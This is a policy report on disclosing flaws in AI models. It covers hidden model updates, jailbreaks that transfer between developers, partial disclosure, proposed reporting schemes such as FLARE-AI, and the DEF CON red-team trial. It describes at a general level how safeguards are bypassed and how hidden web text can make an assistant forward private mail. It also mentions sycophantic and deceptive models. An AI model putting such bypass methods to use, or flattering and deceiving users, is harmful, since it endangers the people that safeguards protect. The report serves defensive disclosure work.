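Fixing a hosted model doesn't reveal the flaw the way a PHP patch does, and outsiders may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine dated or numbered their model versions, but none offered a way to check that the model answering a customer was the one in the published safety tests. Only four published notes on how particular versions' behaviour had changed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

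Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which people might expect to stay the same. OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints showed one change in almost ten endpoint-years of monitoring, while the others averaged about one a year each. The method can't distinguish a repaired safeguard from a change of hardware, so the results don't show how many of the 37 changes were related to flaws.

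Hidden changes to a model affect attackers and defenders differently. An attacker can find out whether a bypass still works by trying it. An honest finder may have trouble proving that a flaw existed if it disappears before anyone else confirms it. A clinic that relies on the chatbot can't tell whether the dangerous answers have stopped unless it runs thousands of tests. Hiding versions makes it easier to fix a flaw quietly, but it makes a published report less useful to the people it is supposed to protect.

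The same model can also behave differently depending on who serves it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own service doesn't, so a flaw may appear on only one of them. A model may also remain available elsewhere after its developer withdraws it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service in April 2026. A useful flaw report needs to include the host and the date as well as the model.

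### One method, many developers

Models from different companies often share weaknesses, probably because their developers use similar training data and methods. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that some inputs developed on open-weight models also got past the safeguards of commercial hosted ones. An attacker can therefore practise privately on a downloaded model and approach the hosted one only with an input that is likely to work. This weakens both the advantage of hosting and Aitel's distinction between attacking your own copy and attacking someone else's server, which assumed that the two were separate.

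*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, describes universal bypasses as coordination problems rather than any single vendor's bugs. Meltdown and Spectre were similar, since each company had to build its own fix. With AI models, the finder may not know which companies are affected, and the first company to receive the report usually doesn't pass it on, as Longpre and colleagues found.

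When a flaw transfers between models, knowing about it is more valuable both to other developers, who can repair their own models, and to attackers, who can switch to whichever model still has the flaw. Suppose that five developers each supply a fifth of the deployers in the worked example. If only one developer has a complete fix, publication does 140 units of net harm. With three fixes it does 20 units of net harm, and with four it does net good. If each fix stops only 80% of the harm, four aren't quite enough and the finder has to wait for the fifth.

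### Copies that nobody can recall

Each repair leaves a PHP exploit with one fewer target. With a safeguard bypass in an open-weight model, the attacker runs the model and the victims are somewhere else. Even if every hospital and bank installed a safer version, an attacker who had kept a copy of the old one could still use the bypass. Waiting for *f* to rise is therefore pointless.

That reasoning doesn't apply when the person running the model is the victim. If hidden text in a web page can make an open-weight email assistant forward private messages, each company that adds a filter or installs a new version leaves attackers one fewer target. This is almost the same as the PHP case, including the many people who never update.

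### Does AI share software's favourable balance?

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called releasing the model in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also used arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

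Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments relied too heavily on software security, where publication is unusually good for defenders. Programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead of a program. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and the habit is too useful to give up.

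Shevlane and Dafoe also did not expect detection to solve this problem. The researchers behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's phone calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

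Their argument is mainly about publishing new AI capabilities, so it applies only partly to flaws in models already in use. A developer that learns of a bypass in its hosted model can repair that specific flaw for everyone at once, which is one of the factors their framework counts in favour of disclosure. Their pessimism applies much more to a bypass in an open-weight model. Even with hosted models, a criminal may respond to a repair by switching to another company's voice generator, which leaves the person answering the telephone no safer.

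The main reply is that secrecy also protects developers from criticism. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledged that openness helps outsiders hold AI labs to account, but left such benefits out of their calculation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give these benefits much more weight, and object to confidentiality agreements that can stop researchers from discussing a bypass even after the developer has fixed it. They think these agreements help companies' reputations more than public safety, because policymakers can't see how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards and publishes results, so he has an interest in being free to publish.

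The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't justify publishing everything. A regulator should be able to learn that a company left a serious bypass open for five months, but neither the regulator nor the public needs a working copy of it.

### Publishing part of what you know

Partial disclosure means telling the public that a flaw exists, roughly what kind it is and how serious it is, without giving a working example. It is particularly useful for safeguard bypasses because many are just text, which takes hardly any skill to copy and paste. Withholding the example therefore removes most of the help to unskilled attackers, while other developers still learn what to test for.

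In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put this into practice for an industry group that builds standard tests of AI systems. They tested how well the safeguards of eight open-weight systems withstood known bypasses. They published an overall grade for each system and how much its safety worsened under attack, but not the bypasses or the code. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the rest, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

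Maple and colleagues asked what the worst realistic harm from publishing each result would be, since nobody can take back a published result. They expect never to publish individual systems' results on weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker who lacks only knowledge could use them to pick a model. They were just as careful about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts told them that individual results would help the organisations that deal with it. They plan to publish those results once they can give margins of error, which is sensible because an inaccurate ranking could send people to the wrong system.

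FAR.AI is more willing to identify specific models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The ranking shows customers and governments which developers have weaker safeguards, but it also shows attackers which models to target first. Publishing the ranking is easier to justify for hosted models, because a developer near the bottom can improve its safeguards for everyone. If an open-weight model ranked low, attackers could use that information for as long as they kept their copies of the model.

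A finder may also hold back some examples from the developer to check the fix. Suppose the finder has 200 inputs that each get past a model's safeguards about 60% of the time, and gives the developer 100 of them. After the repair, the inputs the developer has seen work 2% of the time, but the others still work 40% of the time. The developer has mostly taught the model to recognise the examples, which nobody would have known if the finder had handed over all 200. Holding examples back leaves the developer with less material to work with, but this matters little if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough.

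Even a vague description can help an attacker search, as the PHP leak showed. The protection that partial disclosure gives depends on how hard the flaw was to find. Research by Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Withholding one more example does little to protect models like those, but it probably does much more for a model in which a skilled team took months to find anything.

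### Transluce's two rules

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, turned many of these considerations into a rule in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026. The policy treats two kinds of flaw differently.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that gives malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and that has a specific, feasible fix. The category covers ordinary software vulnerabilities and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal bypasses. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, compared with 90 days for Project Zero and a new limit of 30 for Anthropic. It will wait longer if the developer is making a real effort and both sides agree. If the flaw may transfer to other models, Transluce may also tell other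 developers and hosts.

Most other problems with a model's conduct are behavioural flaws. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is one example, and deception and harm to users' mental health are others. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish these and whether to warn the developer first. It looks at factors such as these:

- Does a specific and feasible fix exist, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
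- Is the developer likely to fix it during a reasonable period of notice?
- Would silence in the meantime protect the public or harm it?

Suppose a chatbot tells users their business plans are brilliant, and nobody knows how to stop it without making the chatbot worse in other ways. Reporting this privately would achieve very little, since the developer can't do much about it. Publishing it would let people discount the praise or choose another chatbot, and would hardly help attackers. By these tests, Transluce should publish without waiting.

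The lack of a fix can also be a reason against publication. If a dangerous safeguard bypass can't be fixed, attackers who read about it could keep using it. Read literally, Transluce's definitions would make such a bypass a behavioural flaw, because a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix. The policy makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and it mentions open-weight models that nobody can patch. The outcome is sensible, but it depends on the exception and on Transluce's judgment rather than on the two categories.

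There is also no time limit for behavioural flaws, so a developer can't know in advance how long it has. Another exception lets Transluce skip the warning if a developer offers researchers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against them. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but if attackers can exploit the flaw, users bear most of the risk.

### Sorting four flaws

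Each of these invented flaws is serious, but they call for different treatment because different people gain from learning about them.

| Flaw | Who gains from publication | What to publish, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased hiring scores | Applicants, employers and other developers | The full evidence, once the statistics are sound |
| Bad medical advice | Patients and doctors | A warning at once, with the error rate |
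| Universal bypass in a hosted model | Other developers and regulators, but also attackers | A description after the repairs, without a working example |
| Flaw in an open-weight model | Its users if they are the victims, attackers if it is a bypass | Protective advice early for the first, very little detail for the second |

If people learn that a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group, those applicants can challenge their rejections and employers can stop using the tool. This knowledge is non-rival. The main reason to delay publishing it is that the claim might be wrong. Cattell and colleagues warn that a biased sample can make a fair model look unfair, and that a small difference may fall within the industry's accepted margin. The developer should get a chance to check the figures, but that doesn't require three months of secrecy. Knowledge of a different flaw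 in the same tool could be rival. If a certain phrase raised anyone's score, the first applicants to learn it would gain at the others' expense, and their advantage would shrink as more people used it.

Bad medical advice from a chatbot is more urgent, because patients may act on it tomorrow. Whoever finds the flaw should tell the developer and the public at the same time. A warning that the chatbot gets 1% of doses wrong in Welsh is much more useful than a frightening screenshot, which might lead patients to stop using it altogether. Some of them may have no better source of advice and could be worse off without it.

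Coordinated disclosure is best suited to universal bypasses. Attackers want this knowledge, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past safeguards. The finder should tell every affected developer they can identify and wait for the repairs, up to a deadline. Once the repairs are out, the public can learn how serious the bypass was and how long each company took to fix it. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder can put pressure on the developer by publishing that fact while keeping the method private.

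The open-weight flaw is the hardest to judge. If it lets attackers hijack an assistant, users need to know which feature to switch off, even though the advice gives attackers a clue. If it lets people bypass safeguards, publishing the method can't get the copies that attackers hold fixed. But the extra harm may be small, because people with some technical skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and then share the altered copy. Where such copies are easy to find, a new bypass for the original model is of little use to attackers. Someone who finds a bypass should check for these copies before assuming that keeping it secret protects anybody.

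## What have researchers proposed for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI?

Most proposals since 2024 adapt practices from software security. Researchers have asked AI developers to state what their models are for, not to punish people who test the models in good faith, and to accept reports on a standard form. They have also designed independent bodies that would pass reports on to every developer whose models have the same flaw, much as CERT/CC does for software. Hackers tried one proposal at a conference in 2024, and another became a working website in July 2026. There is no published evidence yet that any of these proposals gets flaws fixed sooner.

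### Writing down what a model is for

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which starts with the developer's documentation. Their definition of a flaw depends on a model's intent and scope, so the developer would have to state both in a longer version of the model card. Many developers already publish model cards to describe a model's uses and limits.

The intent section contains a mission statement and, where possible, numbers. In one of their examples, a program that detects malicious software is expected to have two error rates for any customer with more than 100 machines: it wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten. A customer who finds that it misses three in ten can report a flaw without having to argue about what the developer meant. The scope section lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within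 a year, so that people don't spend time reporting them.

If flaws are judged against what a developer promises, a developer that promises less has fewer flaws. A company could label a chatbot "for entertainment only" even if millions of people ask it about their health. Cattell and colleagues therefore add a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people rely on it, whether or not the developer planned for it. They suggest setting the threshold as a share of users or a number of deployments, but don't specify a figure. If 2% of a chatbot's 100 million users ask it about doses of medicine, a 5% threshold would leave out two million people. A lower threshold for uses where mistakes are dangerous would make more sense.

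To report a flaw, the finder submits some inputs, the model's faulty outputs, and an argument that these outputs contradict the model's card. Software reruns the inputs to check that the model behaves that way. The developer can still reject the report as out of scope, or on statistical grounds, for example because the finder picked only the failures. The finder can then appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may look at data that the developer wants to keep confidential from the finder.

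An appeal matters more for general-purpose AI than for most software, because a developer can nearly always reply that the bad answers are within the normal error rate. It is less clear who would appoint and pay the panel. Cattell and colleagues suggest using the expert panels that some policy proposals would set up to audit AI systems, and they expect few disputes to reach one.

Sven Cattell, who first wrote down the process, called it the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE system for machine learning. In a note for AI Village, a volunteer group that runs AI events for hackers, Cattell said the paper didn't discuss the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the idea.

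### The trial at DEF CON

AI Village tested parts of this proposal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a filter meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The organisers deliberately promised more in the model card than OLMo could deliver, so these numbers don't show how many flaws people would find with an ordinary card.

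AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* required participants to provide a representative set of examples, not just a single bad answer. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* noted that this was a higher bar than at the previous year's event. The requirement was also unfamiliar to security researchers, who are used to proving a vulnerability with one working exploit. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, most often because they showed only one example of a known failure.

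After half a day, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that contradicted the model card (AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains the change). Participants soon found that they could mass-produce safeguard bypasses at $50 each, so the judges stopped paying for those by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated at first that single prompts didn't count, then earned some of the $50 bounties. The engineer was annoyed when those ended, but went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the small payments. This is only one case, but paying a little for a promising lead and much more for a proven pattern seems a sensible way to train people in unfamiliar research.

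Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card's broad claims had seemed to allow such advice, and the developers changed the card to rule it out. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers gave courts case law that a chatbot had made up. That is optimistic, because the chatbots in those incidents were ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot to find cases probably hasn't read its model card. Changing the card also didn't make the model any less likely to give legal advice.

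The judges found one problem in the event's own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system was supposed to refuse it outright, but instead it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse. This made bypasses easier, and participants couldn't see that it was happening. Someone who thought they were reporting a flaw in OLMo might have been reporting a flaw in its connection to WildGuard. This supports Cattell and colleagues' view that the card should describe the whole system.

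Judging the reports took expertise in law, chemistry and what different cultures consider offensive. McGregor and colleagues advise developers to consider ruling out any use for which they can't judge reports. That would save work but conflict with the common-use clause, which would bring the use back into scope if enough people relied on it anyway.

The trial showed that hackers can learn to prove a statistical flaw if someone sits down with them and explains how. It didn't really test the independent panel, because staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner decided which reports to accept, while volunteers helped participants make their case. It also didn't test secrecy, since AI Village had promised to publish all the data soon afterwards. McGregor and colleagues still regard what to disclose, and when, as an open question.

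### Safe harbour and the law

Everyone at DEF CON had permission to attack the model, but third-party researchers usually don't have it. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 other researchers asked AI developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

Both promises deal with the developer's terms of service. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which announces a later proposal, Longpre and Appel note that these terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, such a ban would cover a script that asks a medical chatbot 2,000 questions to measure its error rate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, even when the aim is to check that the model refuses. A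 developer could sue for breach of contract, but closing the researcher's account takes much less effort and can end a study halfway through.

US computer-misuse law is a more frightening but less likely threat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows civil lawsuits. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that people who are entitled to see information don't violate the act just because they have an improper purpose. The next year, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to pursue someone just for typing unusual questions into a chatbot. But the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover testing a hiring tool for bias, because it was written for security research.

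Researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover tests of whether AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing content. NTIA, a government agency that the Office must consult, supported the request.

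The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for this kind of work, told the Office that more than 350 AI researchers and professionals had signed an open letter saying that fear of legal trouble was holding research back. The letter is weak evidence of how much research they have abandoned, because the signers want protection. But better evidence would be hard to get, since there is no record of studies that researchers were too afraid to start.

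The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, said that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Suzy Wilson, also of the Office, told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning because it implies that common ways of testing AI don't violate Section 1201.

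The ruling removes some of the worry about copyright law, but it also supports the researchers' main complaint. If a platform's power to shut them out is the obstacle, an exemption from Section 1201 would not help much. Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states, including four that had become law, and found no safe harbour for researchers in any of them. None of the bills makes researchers liable for anything either. They regulate large developers, who must plan for catastrophes such as a cyberattack that a model carries out or helps with.

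The study is mainly about people who use AI to test other systems. It suggests that a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks gives a developer one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. The bills apply only to disasters, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but they require developers to restrict the abilities that could lead to one. disclose.io calls this argument an inference, and it is plausible, though developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Connecticut's law handles authorised testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorised test isn't an attack, although a developer may still block it.

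### Would safe harbour protect attackers?

A developer's promise not to sue researchers would do little to help an attacker who claimed to be one. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors, and fear of breaching the terms of service probably wasn't what held criminals back. Longpre and Appel would also withhold protection if there is evidence that a researcher broke the developer's rules of engagement. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), such rules require people to avoid harming users, protect privacy and responsibly report what they find. Stealing customers' messages would break these rules.

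The promise not to close accounts is riskier. If a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, the harm may be done as soon as they read the answer, before anyone knows whether they plan to report it. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 accounts a month for requesting such instructions, and 20 of them belong to honest researchers. If the developer keeps open every account whose owner claims to be doing research, the owners of the other 980 will soon learn to claim it too.

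The developer could instead suspend all 1,000 accounts and quickly restore those whose owners can show they were doing real research. The 20 researchers would lose a few days. Another option is to register researchers before they start, but then the developer would know who was testing its model and could turn away its critics. The 2024 proposal therefore suggested letting outside bodies such as universities vet researchers. That seems the best arrangement for dangerous subjects, but someone testing a chatbot for flattery shouldn't need vetting.

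### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a wider plan for reporting flaws that included safe harbour. They came from 24 organisations, including universities, bounty platforms, Google and Microsoft, although an employee's co-authorship doesn't commit a company to the proposal. Longpre told Stanford HAI that neither of the usual ways of reporting a flaw, emailing the developer privately or complaining on social media, ensures that anyone fixes it.

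The plan begins with a standard flaw report. The finder identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it breaks. If the flaw is a tendency to give bad answers, the finder should also include how often they appear. The report doesn't depend on a detailed model card, unlike Cattell and colleagues' process. A developer that has promised very little can still receive a valid report, but it has more room to dispute whether the behaviour is a flaw.

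Developers would also provide somewhere to send the report and a way for an anonymous finder to stay in touch during the investigation. Many offer only an email address. Longpre and Appel want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, so someone could earn money for proving that a model discriminates. The large number of $50 bypasses at DEF CON suggests that developers would need to set the evidence they require before they start paying.

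The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who might need to act. For one flaw, that could include the model's developer, the companies that host it, the makers of apps built on it and developers of similar models. A finder can't easily reach all of them alone, because companies don't always say whose model their product uses. For sensitive flaws, the center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and consider requests for more time.

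A center like this would hold reports of many unfixed flaws, which would make it a more attractive target for attackers than any one developer. In a hypothetical example, 20 developers each hold reports of ten unfixed flaws, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. On average, attackers get two reports. If a center holds copies of all 200 and has the same 1% chance of a break-in, it adds another two to the average. But the center's risk is a small chance of losing all 200 at once, and developers would struggle to fix so many flaws before attackers used them. Because the center would attract more attackers, its chance of a break-in might well be higher than 1%.

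This is a good reason to store as little as possible, but it doesn't mean there should be no coordinator. Once the developers had the details of how a flaw works, the center could delete them and keep only a description and a deadline. It also wouldn't need to keep a flaw secret if attackers couldn't use it.

### Advice from two British agencies

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published principles for developers running programmes that invite outsiders to report safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these programmes should have a clear scope, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique number. Developers should also look for weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders. A check before DEF CON, for example, could have saved participants from spending time on OLMo's misconfigured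 filter.

The agencies warned that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer needs mature security practices before starting one, or it may mishandle the reports. The advice draws partly on the AI Security Institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

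The agencies were less certain about who should be allowed to take part. Open programmes bring in more varied reports, but invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes their suggestion of a hybrid, in which anyone can take part but "trusted testers are given extra access". This suits the differences between flaws quite well, since a developer could take reports of ordinary misbehaviour from everyone and let only vetted people test its safeguards against weapons questions. However, the principles apply to one developer at a time, and the agencies left open how developers should work together on a bypass that affects several models.

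### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of what the 2025 proposal described. In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. They also surveyed existing reporting forms. Their form has six required fields, with up to 30 for those willing to fill them in, as a compromise between senders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted a lot of detail.

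The paper includes a sample report in which a researcher has found that anyone with ordinary paid access to an OpenAI model could work out part of its hidden internals. The report form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the sample, the answers are yes, yes and no.

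If the last answer had been yes, the form would have stopped and directed the researcher to the proper authorities. Possessing such material is a crime in many countries, so attaching it as evidence could break the law, and no developer's safe harbour can protect the researcher from prosecution. The other two answers determine which questions come next. A researcher who says nobody could exploit the flaw doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

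The answer to the question about harm is debatable. The researcher found the flaw by testing, which doesn't obviously count as harm, although OpenAI might feel that it had lost a secret. Longpre and colleagues reworded the question after some of the experts complained that an earlier version was ambiguous, but two honest people could probably still classify the same flaw differently and send it down different paths.

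The researcher then names the model, describes the flaw, rates its severity as high and explains how to reproduce it. Under policy violations, the sample refers to an implicit expectation that a model's internals stay private. The researcher also says they intend to publish within 30 days, which CERT/CC and other recipients need to know to judge how urgent the report is.

At the last step, the researcher can download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which largely avoids creating a central store that would attract attackers. If the researcher wants to send the report, the site suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and converts the report into the format each one uses. Possible recipients include dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and public databases. The design lets developers see the full technical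 details while incident databases get only what is safe to publish.

Sending one report to several developers is the main improvement for transferable flaws, but it also makes it easy to tell too many people. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the report, as in the earlier example of an embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% with five recipients and about 14% with 30. A human coordinator would ask which of the 30 could do anything about the flaw. On FLARE-AI, the finder makes that decision, perhaps for the first time. For dangerous bypasses, it would be safer to send the report only to CERT/CC and the developer, and let CERT/CC decide who else needs it.

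The same feature multiplies the time wasted on bad reports. If it takes half an hour to rule out a false report, sending it to ten organisations takes up five hours. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which filters reports by the sender's record. But FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously, and an anonymous sender has no record. Recipients may end up reading anonymous reports last, which would disadvantage people who fear legal trouble, since they have the most reason to leave out their names.

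It is too early to say how well any of this works. When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped to fix confusing questions. Nobody has yet compared how many flaws people report, or how quickly developers respond, with and without it.

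### A clearinghouse for safeguard bypasses

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a first step and proposed a clearinghouse that would do more of the work itself, but only for safeguard bypasses. It would take reports all year, check who sent them, and grade each bypass on a public scale. Outside specialists would judge whether a model's answer was actually dangerous. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. After the embargo, it would pay the finder and help them publish.

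| | Disclosure Coordination Center | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws covered | All kinds | Nearly all kinds | Safeguard bypasses |
| Who assesses a report | The center, then developers | Each recipient | The clearinghouse and outside experts |
| Who keeps the report | The center and recipients | Recipients | The clearinghouse and recipients |
| Who sets the embargo | The center | Nobody, though finders state their plans | The clearinghouse |
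| Payment for finders | From developers' own bounties | None | From a fund that developers pay into |

Independent grading addresses a conflict of interest, because a developer that has advertised strong safeguards has a reason to call a bypass minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want each developer to publish its own grading scale and let finders appeal to an outside expert, without waiting for a new organisation. They say that if a developer overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the decision should count in published statistics. This appeal process is similar to Cattell and colleagues' adjudication panel, but easier to set up because the developer keeps the final say.

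The clearinghouse would also publish how many bypasses each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. A developer that attracts more researchers would look worse than one whose models nobody tests, so the statistics would need to include how much each model had been tested.

Theft is a greater risk here than with the other designs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse could host collections of bypasses for developers to train their filters on. An attacker who stole such a collection could use it immediately. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage by giving each developer only the examples that work on its own models and deleting them after the repair, but some of the examples would still work on open-weight models that nobody can repair.

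Identity checks make sense when the reports contain instructions for weapons, but they will put off people who fear being sued. The clearinghouse would therefore work much better if developers offered safe harbour first.

The clearinghouse would also be hard to fund. If it warns every affected developer, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, a developer can refuse to contribute to the bounty fund and still get the warnings. If it warns only developers who pay, attackers can use the same bypass on other developers' models. A club can normally exclude people who haven't paid without hurting anyone else, but when the clearinghouse excludes a developer, much of the harm would fall on the users of that developer's models and the people attackers use those models to harm. The clearinghouse should warn everyone and get developers to pay some other way, such as through a legal duty to contribute,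 or rely on public funding.

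## What do AI developers accept today, and what happens to reports?

Most AI developers accept reports of ordinary security holes, but few accept reports that someone got past a model's safeguards. In 2025 more than a third of AI companies had no public way to report a flaw of any kind. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for bypasses that could help someone make biological weapons, but the finder must sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Outsiders have a hard time learning what happens to a report once it is submitted, because the companies grade reports themselves and rarely reveal how long repairs take.

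### What 264 companies accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (earlier titled *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*), Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for channels for reporting flaws at 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms and the companies' websites. They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme that didn't pay, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

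Companies that build models did much better than average. Only 8% of them had no channel, and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although those products may be harder for outsiders to attack. Many other companies build apps on someone else's model, so they may receive reports of flaws they can't fix. Piao and colleagues want them to forward such reports or tell the people who found the flaws whose model they use.

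The table shows how often a policy explicitly accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its hidden parts) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hijacking a model with planted instructions) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
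| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages, because the counts are small. If one more company had accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, the share would have doubled. The paper's introduction also gives 17% for hallucinations, which doesn't match its counts.

One explanation for the order is that companies accept reports of flaws that cost them money. Google, for instance, justified accepting reports of model extraction by pointing out that models contain sensitive intellectual property. But the flaws near the top of the table are also easier to prove and repair. Someone who gains access to another customer's files can demonstrate it, and the company can check that its fix blocks that access. A hallucination is usually one instance of a broader error rate, so a single example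 proves very little. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the survey can't show how much each contributes.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups by how they treat AI flaws:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** They explain which AI flaws they accept or where else to send them. Nine of these actively encourage reports, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.
- **Silent (115 companies).** They accept reports but don't mention AI.
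- **Restrictive (103 companies).** They refuse reports about AI or have no channel.

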